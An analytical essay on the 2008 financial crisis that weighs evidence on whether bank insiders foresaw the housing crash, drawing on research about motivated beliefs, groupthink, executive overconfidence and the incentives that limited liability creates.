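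In December 2005, analysts at another bank wrote that a national decline in house prices was a remote risk. They reasoned that national prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972, and that regional falls had come with deep regional recessions, which few economists were predicting. When the rating agency Standard & Poor's estimated that subprime loans would lose 5.8 percent in a severe housing downturn, these analysts objected that losses would be more than twice as high. They were still bullish because they did not expect the downturn.

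The worst mistakes came when banks turned these tranches into CDOs. Mortgage analysts modeled how each loan would respond to a fall in house prices. CDO analysts instead looked at how often lower-rated tranches had run into trouble together in the past, which had hardly ever happened because prices had never fallen nationally in their data. At the Swiss bank UBS, mortgage analysts published research showing that even a small fall in prices would wipe out the lower-rated tranches of subprime deals. Meanwhile, UBS was creating and buying CDOs that such a fall would make nearly worthless, and it had lost $38.2 billion on mortgages by June 2008. Foote and colleagues suggest that employees who saw the danger may have had no incentive to speak up, or that nobody listened. Either way, a warning in a bank's files is weak evidence of what people elsewhere in the bank believed.

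In August 2007, about a year after house prices had started to fall, Joseph Cassano said that AIG could hardly lose a dollar on its mortgage CDOs. In 2005, Lehman's analysts had given a one-in-twenty chance to a scenario that would ruin the kind of tranche from which banks built CDOs. So a loss was plausible even by the industry's own optimistic estimates. Cassano may have been calming shareholders, but he may also have believed what he said, because the CDO analysts' methods would have supported it.

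### Were the forecasts sincere?

In a comment published with the paper by Gerardi and colleagues, the economist Deborah Lucas doubts that bank research reveals what anyone believed. Research reports are a sales tool, and predicting a housing crash would have amounted to telling clients not to buy the bank's mortgage securities. After the crisis, banks also had a legal reason to insist that nobody could have predicted it, since the alternative was admitting that they had knowingly sold dangerous investments.

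Lucas thinks investors saw the danger of defaults and had become more willing to accept it. By 2004 the extra interest they demanded for holding risky corporate debt had fallen to less than half its historical average, and it stayed low until mid-2007. Lucas doesn't attribute this to investors expecting few defaults, because companies were also issuing much more of the riskiest debt, and such increases had usually been followed by more defaults.

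Her objection to the reports is a good one, especially against the 5 percent figure, because a salesperson would most want to understate the probability. It is weaker against the claim that analysts understood the losses, since a pure sales brochure would hardly have included a 17.1 percent loss. And if the banks were optimistic only in front of customers, they should have kept little of the product for themselves. But on the eve of the crisis, Wall Street securities firms still held about $130 billion of mortgage CDOs, according to a Lehman estimate that Foote and colleagues cite. By June 2008, eight financial institutions had each lost more than $14 billion on mortgages.

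These holdings count strongly against the view that banks were secretly sure of a crash. But they don't refute Lucas's theory, because someone who knowingly accepts a risk also holds the asset. An analyst who honestly thought the chance of a crash was 5 percent and one who privately thought it was 15 percent, but considered the risk worth taking, could both have held the same assets.

### Deceiving the buyers

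An issuer can sell a bad loan without deceiving the buyer. Issuers labeled loans with codes that showed what the lender had checked. "SIVA", for example, meant that the borrower had stated an income and the lender had verified only the assets. Investors in these loans could see that nobody had confirmed the borrower's income. Foote and colleagues emphasize how much of this information was public. Its availability is a strong argument against the idea that insiders completely hid the decline in lending standards.

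Investors' information about the loans was sometimes false or incomplete. Gerardi and colleagues found that homebuyers were borrowing more heavily against their homes in ways that investors could only partly see. When they presented the paper, the economist Austan Goolsbee added that lenders let borrowers lie about whether they would live in the house. This matters because people abandon a second home more readily than the one they live in.

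The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged a different kind of deceit in a 2007 Goldman Sachs CDO called Abacus. It charged Goldman with fraud for not properly disclosing that John Paulson, who was betting against the deal, had helped choose the securities on which it depended. Goldman had given investors an identification number for each of those securities, and a careful buyer could have looked up the loans behind them.

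The most vivid evidence is the internal e-mails and instant messages that Cheng and colleagues cite from four lawsuits against Morgan Stanley, Deutsche Bank and JPMorgan Chase. The messages came mostly from people who issued CDOs and whose job was to understand what the securities were worth, and rarely from top executives. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded more broadly that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions" in the years before the collapse.

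The e-mails show that some insiders despised what they were selling, but not how many did, because lawyers look through huge numbers of messages for the worst ones. An insider who called a security garbage may have been predicting that the whole market was about to collapse, but could also have meant only that the borrowers had lied about their incomes or that the price was too high.

Optimism can even encourage deceit. In the earlier example, suppose the lender had overstated the household's income to investors. If prices rise, the investors get their money back and may never notice. A banker who expects prices to rise can therefore think the lie is harmless, while one who expects them to fall knows that investors will lose money, look for someone to blame and perhaps sue. The optimist has less reason to be honest, so misreporting is poor evidence that the person responsible was a pessimist.

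Misdescribing loans is better evidence of a milder cynicism, a willingness to impose a known risk on other people. Someone who would misdescribe a loan to a customer probably would not worry much about a one-in-twenty chance that the customer would be ruined.

### What an outsider could have worked out

Anyone with the right data could have estimated how many foreclosures a fall in house prices would cause. Gerardi and colleagues tested a model that used only data available at the end of 2004, then gave it the house prices that actually followed. Using Massachusetts property records from 2000 to 2004, the model predicted about 85 percent of the foreclosures by the end of 2007 among people who had bought with subprime loans in 2004. For 2005 buyers, it predicted 63 percent.

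This is impressive because prices in Massachusetts had only risen during those five years. The model estimated how much safer borrowers became as their equity grew, and extended the relationship to borrowers with none. Nicholas Souleles, another economist who commented on the paper, cautions that this depends on choosing the right mathematical form for the relationship, which an analyst in 2004 could not have known. The model did worse when it used data back to 1990, which included a housing slump. It predicted only a little over half of the foreclosures among 2004 buyers and a third among 2005 buyers, perhaps because subprime home purchases had been rare in the earlier years.

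Investors could also have seen which banks were fragile. In *Were Information Intermediaries Sensitive to the Financial Statement-based Leading Indicators*, Desai, Rajgopal and Yu took warning signs from the accounts that American bank holding companies filed for the end of 2006. Several of these signs were associated with bank failures from 2008 to 2010. The researchers then checked who had reacted to the signs.

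Short sellers, who borrow a company's shares and sell them to bet that the price will fall, increased their bets against banks before the 2008 crisis. The study measures abnormal short interest, which is the percentage of a company's shares sold short beyond what is usual for such a company. For the average bank, it was only 0.66 percent in March 2005, but two years later it had reached 2.4 percent, and by March 2008 it was 4.48 percent. Short sellers bet more against banks whose accounts looked weaker, and this link strengthened over time.

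Stock analysts barely changed their average recommendations over the same three years, and their recommendations did not become more sensitive to the warning signs. Standard & Poor's ratings hardly changed either, though the study had ratings for only 59 banks. When analysts and the rating agency did react, they tended to do so after short sellers, with the agency last. Short sellers and analysts may have reacted differently because of their incentives. A short seller makes money by being right about a bad bank, while an analyst may work for a firm that wants the bank's business.

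The short sellers were not necessarily forecasting a crash. Much of the increase in short selling came late, since trouble in subprime securities was already visible in the first quarter of 2007. Desai and colleagues also took some of their warning signs from discussions of what had gone wrong in the crisis, so they had the benefit of hindsight. The most telling result comes from March 2005 and March 2006, when short sellers were already betting more heavily against weaker-looking banks. They could do that by reading accounts carefully, without any view on national house prices. Their success suggests that bank insiders, who had better information, could at least have known how exposed their own firms were.

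House prices were much harder to predict, as the disagreement among economists suggests. In the discussion of the paper by Gerardi and colleagues, the economist Robert Hall said that prices had reached unprecedented levels compared with rents and incomes, which signaled a high chance of a fall. Analysts at one of the five banks had warned in November 2005 that the record of steady prices was partly an illusion, because prices had often fallen after adjusting for inflation. That was a reason to worry, but it didn't show when a crash would come.

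### Was it just bad luck?

Defenders of the insiders argue that the crash was unlikely. A one-in-twenty event can happen without proving that the odds were wrong. Gerardi and colleagues conclude that at the start of 2005 it was "genuinely possible to be convinced" that American house prices would not fall substantially. Foote and colleagues go further and compare bubbles to earthquakes, which scientists can explain but not predict.

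A writer at Econlib wondered in 2013 how Lehman's experts could "nail the hard question" of losses but get the easy one wrong, which was whether house prices would keep rising. The price question looks easy now partly because everyone knows that prices fell.

Still, the crash is some evidence about the odds. Suppose an observer had thought beforehand that the chance of a crash was equally likely to be 5 percent or 30 percent. A crash is six times as likely if the chance was 30 percent, so afterward the observer should be about 86 percent confident in the higher figure. This calculation overstates the evidence a little, because people study failed forecasts and forget most of the successful ones.

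The analysts' main argument was also weaker than they thought. If each year from 1972 to 2004 had an independent 8.7 percent chance of a national price fall, all 33 years would still pass without one about one time in twenty. That same annual chance implies roughly a 24 percent chance of at least one fall in the next three years. This model oversimplifies house prices, and one bad year is milder than Lehman's meltdown scenario. But three decades without a fall could not justify calling the risk remote, especially after a price rise unprecedented in that period. Prices in Massachusetts had fallen by more than 20 percent between 1988 and 1992, and some countries had seen national declines.

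Luck is an even poorer excuse for what happened after house prices started falling. Gennaioli and Shleifer, writing for the World Economic Forum, reject the claim by former officials such as Timothy Geithner and Hank Paulson that crises cannot be reliably foreseen. Well before Lehman failed, the International Monetary Fund was predicting that American banks would lose hundreds of billions of dollars, and several institutions had already needed rescuing. Yet in August 2008 the Federal Reserve still expected only a small slowdown if house prices kept falling. Their argument is convincing for 2007 and 2008, when losses were mounting, but it does not show that a banker in 2005 should have foreseen the fall in prices.

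The better criticism of Lehman's 2005 estimate is that a 5 percent chance of a meltdown was already high enough to require preparation. A bank that accepts a 5 percent chance of ruin every three years has about a 23 percent chance of being ruined within fifteen years. Insiders who believed Lehman's probabilities still had good reason to ask whether their firms could survive a meltdown.

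## How people who profit from a belief come to share it

Lehman's analysts gave their lowest probability to the scenario that would have hurt Lehman most. They may well have believed the figure, but it was also convenient for people who sold mortgage securities. A motivated belief is one that someone holds partly because it is pleasant or profitable, unlike a plain error, which a person with nothing at stake would also make.

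Bank insiders' home purchases and unsold shares cannot tell us whether they simply made an error or came to believe something because they profited from it, since a sincere believer would act the same way in either case. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A longer history of house prices might correct a simple error, but it will do little for someone who has a reason not to look at it.

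### Mistakes that need no motive

After a run of good news, people tend to think about the outcomes that the news has made more likely and to neglect the rest. Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015), in *Neglected Risks*, base a theory of financial crises on this habit. Gennaioli and Shleifer's book *A Crisis of Beliefs* gives a formula for it. In the simplest version, people multiply the correct probability of each outcome by the factor by which the news has changed it, then scale the results so that they add up to 100 percent. With invented numbers:

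| Outcome | Probability before the news | Correct probability after good news | What people believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices rise | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| House prices stay flat | 30% | 20% | 12% |
| House prices crash | 10% | 5% | 2% |

For the crash, the calculation is 5 × (5 ÷ 10) = 2.5, which scaling reduces to about 2. The good news halved the chance of a crash, but people react as though it had fallen by more than three-quarters. A security that loses money only in a crash now looks more than twice as safe as it is. Investors who want safe assets will buy a lot of it, and the extra lending pushes house prices up further, which is more good news.

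On this theory, everyone who hears the same news makes the same mistake, whatever they stand to gain. Gennaioli and Shleifer's main evidence is that the optimism was widespread. In their World Economic Forum article, they add that the stock market rewarded banks for betting on housing, so outside investors seem to have approved.

The optimism was widespread, which is stronger evidence against bailouts as the main cause than it is for plain error. Almost everyone involved had something at stake. Homeowners stood to gain a great deal from rising house prices, and rating agencies had fees to earn. Renters would have made a better comparison group than homeowners. "Neglect" is also too strong a word for Lehman's analysts, who described a meltdown scenario and gave it a probability.

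A simpler error is extrapolation, which means expecting a recent trend to continue. Barberis (2018), in *Psychology-based Models of Asset Prices and Trading Volume*, treats it as one of three main ways psychology can explain asset prices. If extrapolation drove the boom, the most optimistic people should have lived where prices had risen fastest. The securitization agents of Southern California fit that prediction, though there were only a few dozen of them.

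Carvalho, Gao and Ma (2019), in *Loan Spreads and Credit Cycles*, similarly found that loan officers lending to large companies overreacted to recent changes in house prices near their own properties when they set spreads. A spread is the interest a borrower pays above a benchmark rate, and a lower one usually means that the lender sees less risk. The researchers looked up the officers' properties and compared local house price growth with the officers' spreads.

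The effect appeared only when the borrowing company owned real estate, and only during booms and busts in house prices. Mood is therefore an unlikely explanation, since an officer who merely felt richer would have been generous to every borrower. Carvalho and colleagues conclude that recent personal experience shapes what even sophisticated lenders believe about property values.

There is no obvious reason for loan officers' pay to depend on house prices in their own neighborhoods, so the result looks more like error than a belief they are paid to hold. It isn't a perfect test, because people who own property also hope it will gain value. But it does show that ordinary experience can change professional judgments without the influence of a bonus.

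### When a stake changes the belief

Researchers can test whether motives affect beliefs by randomly giving people a stake in an outcome. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) reviews several such experiments. In one, Mayraz assigned people to buy or sell at a future price and paid them for predicting that price accurately. Their predictions still varied with whether they would gain from a high or low price.

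Eil and Rao gave people repeated news about how they ranked on an IQ test. People adjusted their beliefs by roughly the right amount after good news, but by too little after bad news. The bias disappeared when the ranks were assigned at random, so that a low rank didn't reflect badly on anyone. This suggests that people weren't just bad at statistics, because then they would have made the same mistake with random ranks.

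Professional investors show a similar pattern. Choi and Lou found that mutual fund managers traded more aggressively after beating the market for a year, as if they had become surer of their skill, but did not measurably cut back after a bad year. The managers who had done well then tended to do worse, so this confidence cost their investors money.

The evidence closest to banking is an experiment by Cole, Kanz and Klapper with bank loan officers in India. The researchers varied how the officers were paid to assess real loan applications from the past. Officers rated the same loans as less risky under more lenient pay schemes than when their pay depended on how the loans performed. Cheng, Raina and Xiong, in *Distorted beliefs and financial sector*, cite the experiment as a sign that badly designed pay can distort judgment itself.

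Because the researchers set the pay, optimists could not have sorted themselves into the lenient schemes, which is a big advantage over every study of the crisis. The ratings are the weak point, because an officer who wants to approve a loan may give it a good rating to justify the decision, without quite believing it. Giving a good rating costs the officer nothing, whereas the securitization agents who bought second homes put their own savings at risk.

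People may also adjust their beliefs to protect their opinion of themselves. A few months after Lehman failed, Landier and Thesmar asked in *Psychologie des illusions financières* (2008) why some bank chiefs had been so incautious when their own fortunes depended on their banks. They suggested that the cause was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with each other or with their conduct. Klodt derives four psychological traps from the same theory in *The Psychology of Financial Crises*.

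Nicholas Barberis applied the idea to mortgage bankers in an essay on the crisis. A banker who feels decent and competent but begins to suspect that the business is dangerous can quit, live with the discomfort, or decide that the business is fairly safe after all. The last is the easiest. According to a summary in *Psychological Causes of Economic Crises* (Udrea, Dobrescu and Dobre, 2018), the two mechanisms Barberis stressed most were this "belief manipulation" and extrapolation, and he thought complex financial innovations were especially dangerous in the hands of people prone to it. That seems plausible, since it is easy to find a comforting interpretation of a security built from a hundred other securities.

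If dissonance shaped bankers' beliefs, they should have grown more confident in mortgage securities after they started selling them. Property records and share filings cannot show whether this happened, because they do not track what the same person thought before and after. The crude e-mails from CDO desks also fit the theory poorly. Someone who calls a product garbage has not persuaded themselves that it is good, though they may have reassured themselves that rising house prices would spare the buyer a loss.

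### How denial spreads through a group

So far each person has fooled only themselves. Bénabou's model describes when one person's refusal to face bad news makes colleagues more likely to refuse as well. It works in five steps:

1. A group has a joint project that may be good or bad. Everyone sees the same news about it.
2. If the news is bad, each person either accepts it or denies it, by forgetting it, explaining it away or avoiding the subject.
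3. Each person decides whether to put more into the project. Those who accept the bad news stop, and those who deny it carry on.
4. While they wait for the result, people feel hope or dread in proportion to what they expect.
5. The result arrives. Each person's payoff depends partly on their own decision and partly on everyone else's.

The payoff in step 5 is:

payoff = θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

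Here θ is the value of the project, which is high after good news (θ_H) and low after bad news (θ_L). The weight α is how much a person's own decision affects what happens to them. Effort is 1 for people who carry on and 0 for people who stop.

In this model, denial does harm because people who deny bad news keep investing in a bad project. There is also a limit to how confident denial can make them, because people who know that they tend to forget bad news cannot fully trust their memory of good news. Someone who always denies bad news can be no more confident than they were before any news came.

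Suppose two traders run a mortgage fund, and each one's decision counts for half (α = ½). Before any news, they think the fund has a 90 percent chance of being sound. If it is sound and both keep buying, each earns 3. If it is unsound, each loses 2 when both keep buying, or 1 when only one does. The effort of buying subtracts 1 from the buyer's payoff. Hope and dread are worth 0.6 times what a trader expects to gain or lose.

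Then bad news arrives. If the second trader accepts it and stops buying, the first can accept it too and end up with 0. Or the first can deny it, which brings the cost of effort, a loss of 1 later on, and the pleasure of expecting 3 in the meantime:

−1 − 1 + (0.6 × 3) = −0.2

Accepting the news is better. (A trader in a pair that normally faces bad news trusts their memory, so one lapse brings the full pleasure of hope.)

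Now suppose the second trader denies the news and keeps buying. The first will lose 1 because of it whatever happens. Accepting the news means knowing this, and dreading it:

−1 − (0.6 × 1) = −1.6

Denying it means a loss of 2, plus the cost of effort. But in the meantime the trader is 90 percent sure that the fund is sound, and so expects (0.9 × 3) − (0.1 × 2) = 2.5:

−1 − 2 + (0.6 × 2.5) = −1.5

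Denial is now slightly better. With the same news and the same temperament, the two traders can end up either both facing the news or both denying it. They lose nothing if both face it and 1.5 each if both deny it, but neither gains by facing it while the other denies it. If the first trader had borne the full result of their own decision and none of the other's, denial would have brought −1 − 2 + (0.6 × 3) = −1.2, and they would have faced the news.

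The general condition is simple. One person's denial makes denial more attractive to the others whenever carrying on does harm after bad news, which means that θ_L is below zero. A colleague's denial then makes the truth worse, and so harder to look at. For both habits to be able to sustain themselves, the harm has to be large enough:

(1 − q) × (θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α) × (−θ_L)

where q is the initial probability that the project is good. The right side is the loss that colleagues' denial inflicts, which is 1 in the example. The left side is the hope that habitual deniers lose because they cannot quite trust themselves, which is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Even then, people need the right temperament. In the example, both habits are possible only if hope and dread are worth between about 0.57 and 0.67 times the expected payoff. Calmer traders always face the news, and more anxious ones never do.

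If a project remains worth pursuing after bad news, the effect reverses. A colleague who ignores the news and carries on then benefits everyone, so the news is less frightening and easier to accept. Bénabou gives the example of bank staff making ordinary mortgages, which usually stay profitable in a mild recession.

### What the groupthink model gets right about banks

The model implies that denial becomes more tempting the more a person's future depends on what colleagues do. Shares that are hard to sell, pensions invested in the employer and skills that are useless elsewhere all increase that dependence. Bénabou notes that employees of Bear Stearns held about 30 percent of its stock until the last day. Loyalty or error could also explain this, but bankers who secretly expected a collapse are unlikely to have kept their shares.

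The version of the model with a market also predicts when denial spreads among people who already own the asset. Investors who keep buying after bad news make the eventual crash deeper. A deeper crash makes further buying more costly for everyone else, but it also increases the loss they would have to admit on what they already hold. If existing holdings are large compared with new purchases, the second effect is stronger and denial spreads. Denial is easier when nobody has to look at a market price. According to a 2007 press report that Bénabou cites, only 36 percent of Lehman's balance sheet and 18 percent of Bear Stearns's consisted of assets that traded in active markets with readily available prices.

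John Paulson and Michael Burry, who made fortunes by betting against mortgages, had no old mortgage positions to defend. Their example fits the idea that people come to share beliefs they profit from, but they are famous because they were right, and plenty of other people without mortgage positions didn't see the crisis coming.

Denial should also spread down a hierarchy. Subordinates have more reason to adopt their boss's delusions than the reverse, because a chief executive's delusion can lead to staff losing their jobs, while a clerk's does the chief executive little harm. UBS does not fit this neatly, because its mortgage analysts published warnings about securities that other employees were buying. Regulators can also fall into denial once the coming losses are too large to prevent and their own reputations are at risk. In lecture slides on the model, Bénabou quotes an official audit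 which found that a division of the Securities and Exchange Commission had noticed "numerous potential red flags" before Bear Stearns collapsed, but had not acted to limit the risks.

Two rival explanations of group error are easy to confuse with this one. People may hide their doubts to please the boss, or they may follow the crowd because they assume that others know something they don't. Employees who were only hiding their doubts should have acted on them in private, so the agents' home purchases are evidence against the first explanation, as Bénabou argues. Following the crowd makes most sense when people have different private information, but much of the worrying data about mortgages was public.

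This is a decent case by elimination, but there is less direct evidence. Bénabou wrote in 2013 that no one had formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm or market, and he supported his model with case studies of disasters such as Enron's collapse and the space shuttle accidents. On the mortgage business, his article relies partly on a 2012 draft by Cheng and colleagues, including a comparison with real estate lawyers that they later dropped. Cheng and colleagues suggest that groupthink and dissonance may have affected sell-side agents and staff at the most exposed firms, whose housing trades did worst. But a few people with expensive homes account for much of the sell-side gap.

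The model also explains why organizations protect dissenters in advance and then ignore them. Before any news arrives, everyone in a group like the two traders would vote for a rule that forces bad news to be disclosed. Denial hurts them even when the project is sound, because they can't fully enjoy good news that they might have made up. Once bad news arrives, people who badly need hope may refuse to listen, and some will pay to silence whoever reports it. Bénabou therefore advises setting up whistleblower protections and appointing devil's advocates early, while people still want them.

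### Choosing optimists

Optimism can also take over a bank without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a mortgage department has 50 optimists and 50 doubters. Each year a fifth of the remaining doubters leave, and optimists take their jobs. The number of optimists after five years is:

100 − (50 × 0.8⁵) ≈ 84

In a boom, doubters make less money and look wrong, so some turnover of this kind seems plausible. Cheng and colleagues suggest that firms may even prefer optimists because they cost less to motivate. Someone who is sure the share price will soar will accept shares instead of cash.

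Macroresilience's *Natural Selection, Self-Deception and the Moral Hazard Explanation of the Financial Crisis* (2010), a blog post, gives another reason. It borrows the biologist Robert Trivers's idea that people deceive others better when they have first deceived themselves. A chief executive who truly believes that borrowing heavily to hold "safe" assets is the best strategy is more convincing to shareholders and regulators than one who knows the bank is gambling with other people's money and has to pretend otherwise, so the believer gets the job.

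If this is right, moral hazard and sincere optimism are compatible explanations. Bailouts and limited liability make the gamble profitable, and competition for jobs favors people who don't see it as a gamble. The profits determine which believers get promoted, even if none of them formed their beliefs because they stood to gain.

Ho, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *CEO overconfidence and financial crisis*, tested whether confident chief executives ran riskier banks. They measured confidence by how executives handled their stock options. An executive with an option to buy a share at $20 when the price is $50 can make $30 by using the option and selling the share immediately. Because the executive's salary, reputation and savings already depend on the bank, a cautious person would usually take much of that money. The researchers therefore classed executives who kept such options for a long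 time as overconfident.

*CEO Overconfidence and Financial Crisis*, Lin's summary of a paper Lin co-wrote, covers listed American banks from 1994 to 2009, a period that included crises in 1998 and 2007–2009. In the calm years, banks with overconfident chief executives increased their lending by about 15 percent a year, 4.6 percentage points more than other banks. Their real estate lending grew by 18 percent, 11.4 points more. Their borrowing relative to the market value of their shares also rose faster.

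In the crisis years, 10.4 percent of the overconfident group failed, compared with 4.2 percent of the others. These percentages could come from as few as 14 failures among 135 cases and 5 among 120, so a few banks may account for the difference. Banks with overconfident chief executives before the 1998 crisis tended to have them again before 2007, despite heavy losses in between. Lin takes this as evidence that some banks have a lasting risk culture and keep hiring the same kind of person.

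The evidence that these executives ran riskier banks is useful, but it is partly circular as evidence of what they believed. Fahlenbrach and Stulz argued that executives who kept valuable options did not expect a crash, and Ho and colleagues call such executives overconfident. Both studies rely on the same behavior, so the second cannot independently confirm the first study's interpretation of it. An executive who was knowingly gambling might have kept options as well as shares.

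The measure can also identify only executives whose banks have boomed, because an option becomes very valuable only after the share price has risen a long way. Those banks may have had further to fall whether or not their chief executives were overconfident. The word "overconfident" assumes that the belief was mistaken, but an executive who held options through a long rise and sold at the top would look just as overconfident until the sale.

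### Optimism in the accounts

Banks set aside reserves for loans that they expect borrowers not to repay, and managers have some freedom over the amount. In *Managerial Beliefs and Banking Behavior*, Silipo, Verga and Hlebik (2023) used these reserves to measure managers' beliefs at 8,890 American banks between 2000 and 2019. They predicted each bank's reserves from public information, such as its bad loans, its profits and the state of the economy. They counted a bank as optimistic if its actual reserves were smaller than predicted, and pessimistic if they were larger.

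The typical bank was optimistic before 2007, pessimistic during the crisis and optimistic again from 2012. Optimism also went with more lending, more borrowing and riskier assets. A major strength of this measure of optimism is that it covers thousands of ordinary banks as well as the famous failures. It also moves closely with a Federal Reserve survey of loan officers about the outlook for their loans.

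"Optimism" is a slightly misleading name, though, because the study found that banks with unusually large reserves did go on to lose more. In the regression, reserves 10 percent above the prediction went with loan write-offs about 0.03 percentage points higher four quarters later, compared with an average of 0.12 percent. So managers who set aside less than expected often did so because they knew their loans were good. Silipo and colleagues accept this, and conclude that for most banks the measure reflects private information more than feelings. The managers with the most extreme reserves, however, badly underestimated their losses.

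Silipo and colleagues try to isolate bank managers' feelings by looking at forecast errors, which jumped in 2007 and 2008. They take the jump as a sign that the crisis surprised managers. But the researchers calculated the forecasts themselves from reserves and public data, rather than collecting them from managers, so the errors show that the losses were hard to predict from that information. The correlation between a bank's errors one and two quarters ahead was 43 percent, which the researchers interpret as lasting optimism or pessimism. A single unexpected slump that lasted several quarters would produce the same correlation.

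Managers also use reserves to make profits look steadier, building them up in good years and running them down in bad ones. Weak banks have an incentive to keep reserves small in a crisis to protect their reported capital. The accounting rules of the time also required banks to hold off on reserving for a loss until it was probable and they could estimate it. A manager who worried in 2005 that a crash might come in 2008 could not simply have set money aside for it. Small reserves before 2007 are consistent with optimism, but these other explanations fit almost as well.

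One finding relevant to selection is that a bank's optimism before 2007 did not help to predict its optimism after 2011. This is hard to reconcile with Lin's account of lasting risk cultures, although the two studies measure different things. One uses chief executives' options, and the other uses the accounts of mostly small banks. Silipo and colleagues conclude that waves of optimism across the whole industry matter more than the temperament of a few chief executives. That seems the safer explanation for why so many banks went wrong at the same time, but it doesn't explain why some went wrong by so much more than others.

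### Motive or mistake?

A financial motive isn't needed to explain any of the findings about real banks. People who simply expected house prices to keep rising would have bought the same homes, kept the same options and set aside the same small reserves. The evidence that does point to a motive comes from experiments in which researchers assigned the financial stakes. These experiments show that a stake can bias people's beliefs even when they are paid to be accurate, but not how much this happened on Wall Street.

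Timing does not clearly distinguish extrapolation from denial. When prices fall, someone who only extrapolates should turn gloomy, while someone in denial should hold out. JPMorgan's analysts were still announcing stabilization well after the peak, which looks like denial, but a person who extrapolates from ten years of price increases will also be slow to react to one bad year. Many insiders at the worst-hit banks did not hold out and began selling more shares in 2006, just as prices turned.

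Short sellers spotted problems before stock analysts did, which points more toward motive as the explanation. But gloomy people may choose to become short sellers, and short sellers may work harder to find problems because they profit from finding them.

Plain error plausibly explains most of the optimism that bankers shared with everyone else, with motive and selection increasing that optimism inside the industry by an unknown amount. To measure that amount, a researcher would need to compare people who had the same information but different stakes, such as mortgage analysts at firms that held mortgage securities and at firms that did not.

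## Does owning shares make bank executives prudent?

Lehman told shareholders in its 2005 annual report that it fostered "a culture of ownership", and Bhagat and Bolton found similar language at Goldman Sachs. The idea is that people who own part of a bank lose money when it makes bad loans, so they look for risks and refuse the bad ones. If so, outsiders can put more trust in executives who own a lot of stock.

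This argument has three premises:

1. The owners bear all of the loss.
2. They care about the long run, and can't sell before the loss appears.
3. They judge the risk correctly.

### A bet that shareholders should take

Take an invented bank with assets of 100. It owes 96 to depositors and other creditors, and the remaining 4 is equity, the part that belongs to shareholders. The bank can make a bet that gains 2 with a probability of 90 percent and loses 20 with a probability of 10 percent. On average the bet loses money:

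(0.9 × 2) − (0.1 × 20) = −0.2

But shareholders can't lose more than their 4, so to them the bet looks like this:

(0.9 × 2) − (0.1 × 4) = +1.4

If the bet fails, creditors bear the other 16 of the loss, or taxpayers do if the government rescues the creditors. An executive who cares only about the value of their shares should take the bet, and owning twice as many shares doubles their expected gain.

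Now suppose that one person owns the bank and would have to cover the whole loss. That owner refuses the bet if they know the odds. If they sincerely believe that the chance of loss is 1 percent, they accept it:

(0.99 × 2) − (0.01 × 20) = +1.78

The table shows what each kind of owner expects to make, depending on what they believe. The middle column uses 5 percent, the probability that Lehman's analysts gave to a housing meltdown.

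| | Believes 10% (correct) | Believes 5% | Believes 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders with 4 to lose | +1.4 | +1.7 | +1.9 |
| Owner who covers the whole loss | −0.2 | +0.9 | +1.8 |

Only an owner who is fully liable and knows the true odds refuses the bet. A better pay scheme can move an executive from the top row to the bottom row, but it cannot correct a mistaken belief about the odds.

Limited liability also weakens the incentive to look for risks. Suppose an owner thinks the chance of loss is equally likely to be 1 percent or 10 percent, and could pay someone to find out which. A fully liable owner would take the bet at 1 percent and refuse it at 10 percent. Finding out is worth 0.1 to them, because it gives them a 50 percent chance of avoiding an average loss of 0.2. Shareholders with only 4 to lose would take the bet either way, so they gain nothing by finding out.

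### Shareholders who wanted the risk

Like the bank in the example, real banks get most of their funding from debt. Bhagat and Bolton put debt at about 90 percent of funding for American banks and about 95 percent for the largest ones, compared with 47 percent for companies in general.

*Yesterday's Heroes*, the paper that traced high pay to high risk, offers some evidence that shareholders welcomed this kind of gamble. In it, Cheng and colleagues start from a standard model of what a firm must pay a manager who dislikes risk:

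pay = pay available elsewhere + cost of effort + ½ × γ × β² × σ²

Here β is the manager's share of the firm's results, σ is how volatile those results are, and γ is how much the manager dislikes risk. If two firms give their managers the same share but one is twice as volatile, the last term is four times as large for the more volatile one.

The data fit the model. Among firms of similar size and type, pay was 0.27 standard deviations higher for each additional standard deviation in the firm's earlier beta, a measure of how strongly its shares move with the stock market. But insiders owned about the same fraction of risky firms as of safe ones.

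If ownership made managers prudent, insiders would presumably have held smaller stakes in the riskiest firms. But the evidence is only a correlation, so it doesn't show what would happen if a particular bank gave its chief executive more stock. The model also allows for equal insider stakes in risky and safer firms, because a risky firm may gain more from a hard-working manager and so be willing to pay for strong incentives.

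The same study found that mutual funds and other institutional investors held larger stakes in the risky, high-paying firms. Pay and risk were unrelated to measures of how well managers had protected themselves from shareholders. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the managers of Bear Stearns, Lehman, Countrywide and AIG were following strategies that their shareholders demanded. If so, giving shareholders more say over pay, as American policymakers did after the crisis, gives more power to the people who wanted the risk.

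The direction of cause is less settled than the paper suggests. Part of its evidence is that the riskier firms were also more productive, which would give shareholders a good reason to like them. But a bank that keeps making the bet in the example also looks highly productive nine years out of ten. And because differences between firms in both pay and risk last for decades, a firm that has always rewarded gambling would show the same pattern.

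Other studies also give little support to the idea that owning shares makes bankers more careful. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Laeven and Levine, who found more risk at banks with large owners. Luo and Song found that chief executives' stockholdings played no role in banks' risk or performance. These results, and the finding that banks whose chief executives had larger stakes did no better in the crisis, make it hard to argue that the problem was simply that bankers owned too few shares.

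### Selling before the loss appears

Suppose the gain in the example shows up in this year's profits, but the loss takes four years to emerge. An executive who can sell their shares at the end of the year will get a price that reflects only the gain, so they would take the bet even if the bank had no debt.

*Bank Risk-Taking and the Real Economy* (Falato, Favara and Scharfstein, 2019) tested whether short-term thinking made the mortgage boom worse. The easiest way for a bank to raise profits quickly is to lower its lending standards, because riskier borrowers pay more interest now and default later. A publicly traded bank has more reason to do this than a private one, whose owners have no daily share price to support.

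The researchers followed 3,693 banks from 1999 to 2006 and compared listed and private banks lending in the same county in the same year. The two groups' lending moved together until 2002. During the boom, mortgage lending at listed banks grew about 9 percentage points a year faster than at private ones, after allowing for each bank's earlier growth. Listed banks' rejection rate was also about 2.5 percentage points lower, compared with an average rejection rate of 23 percent.

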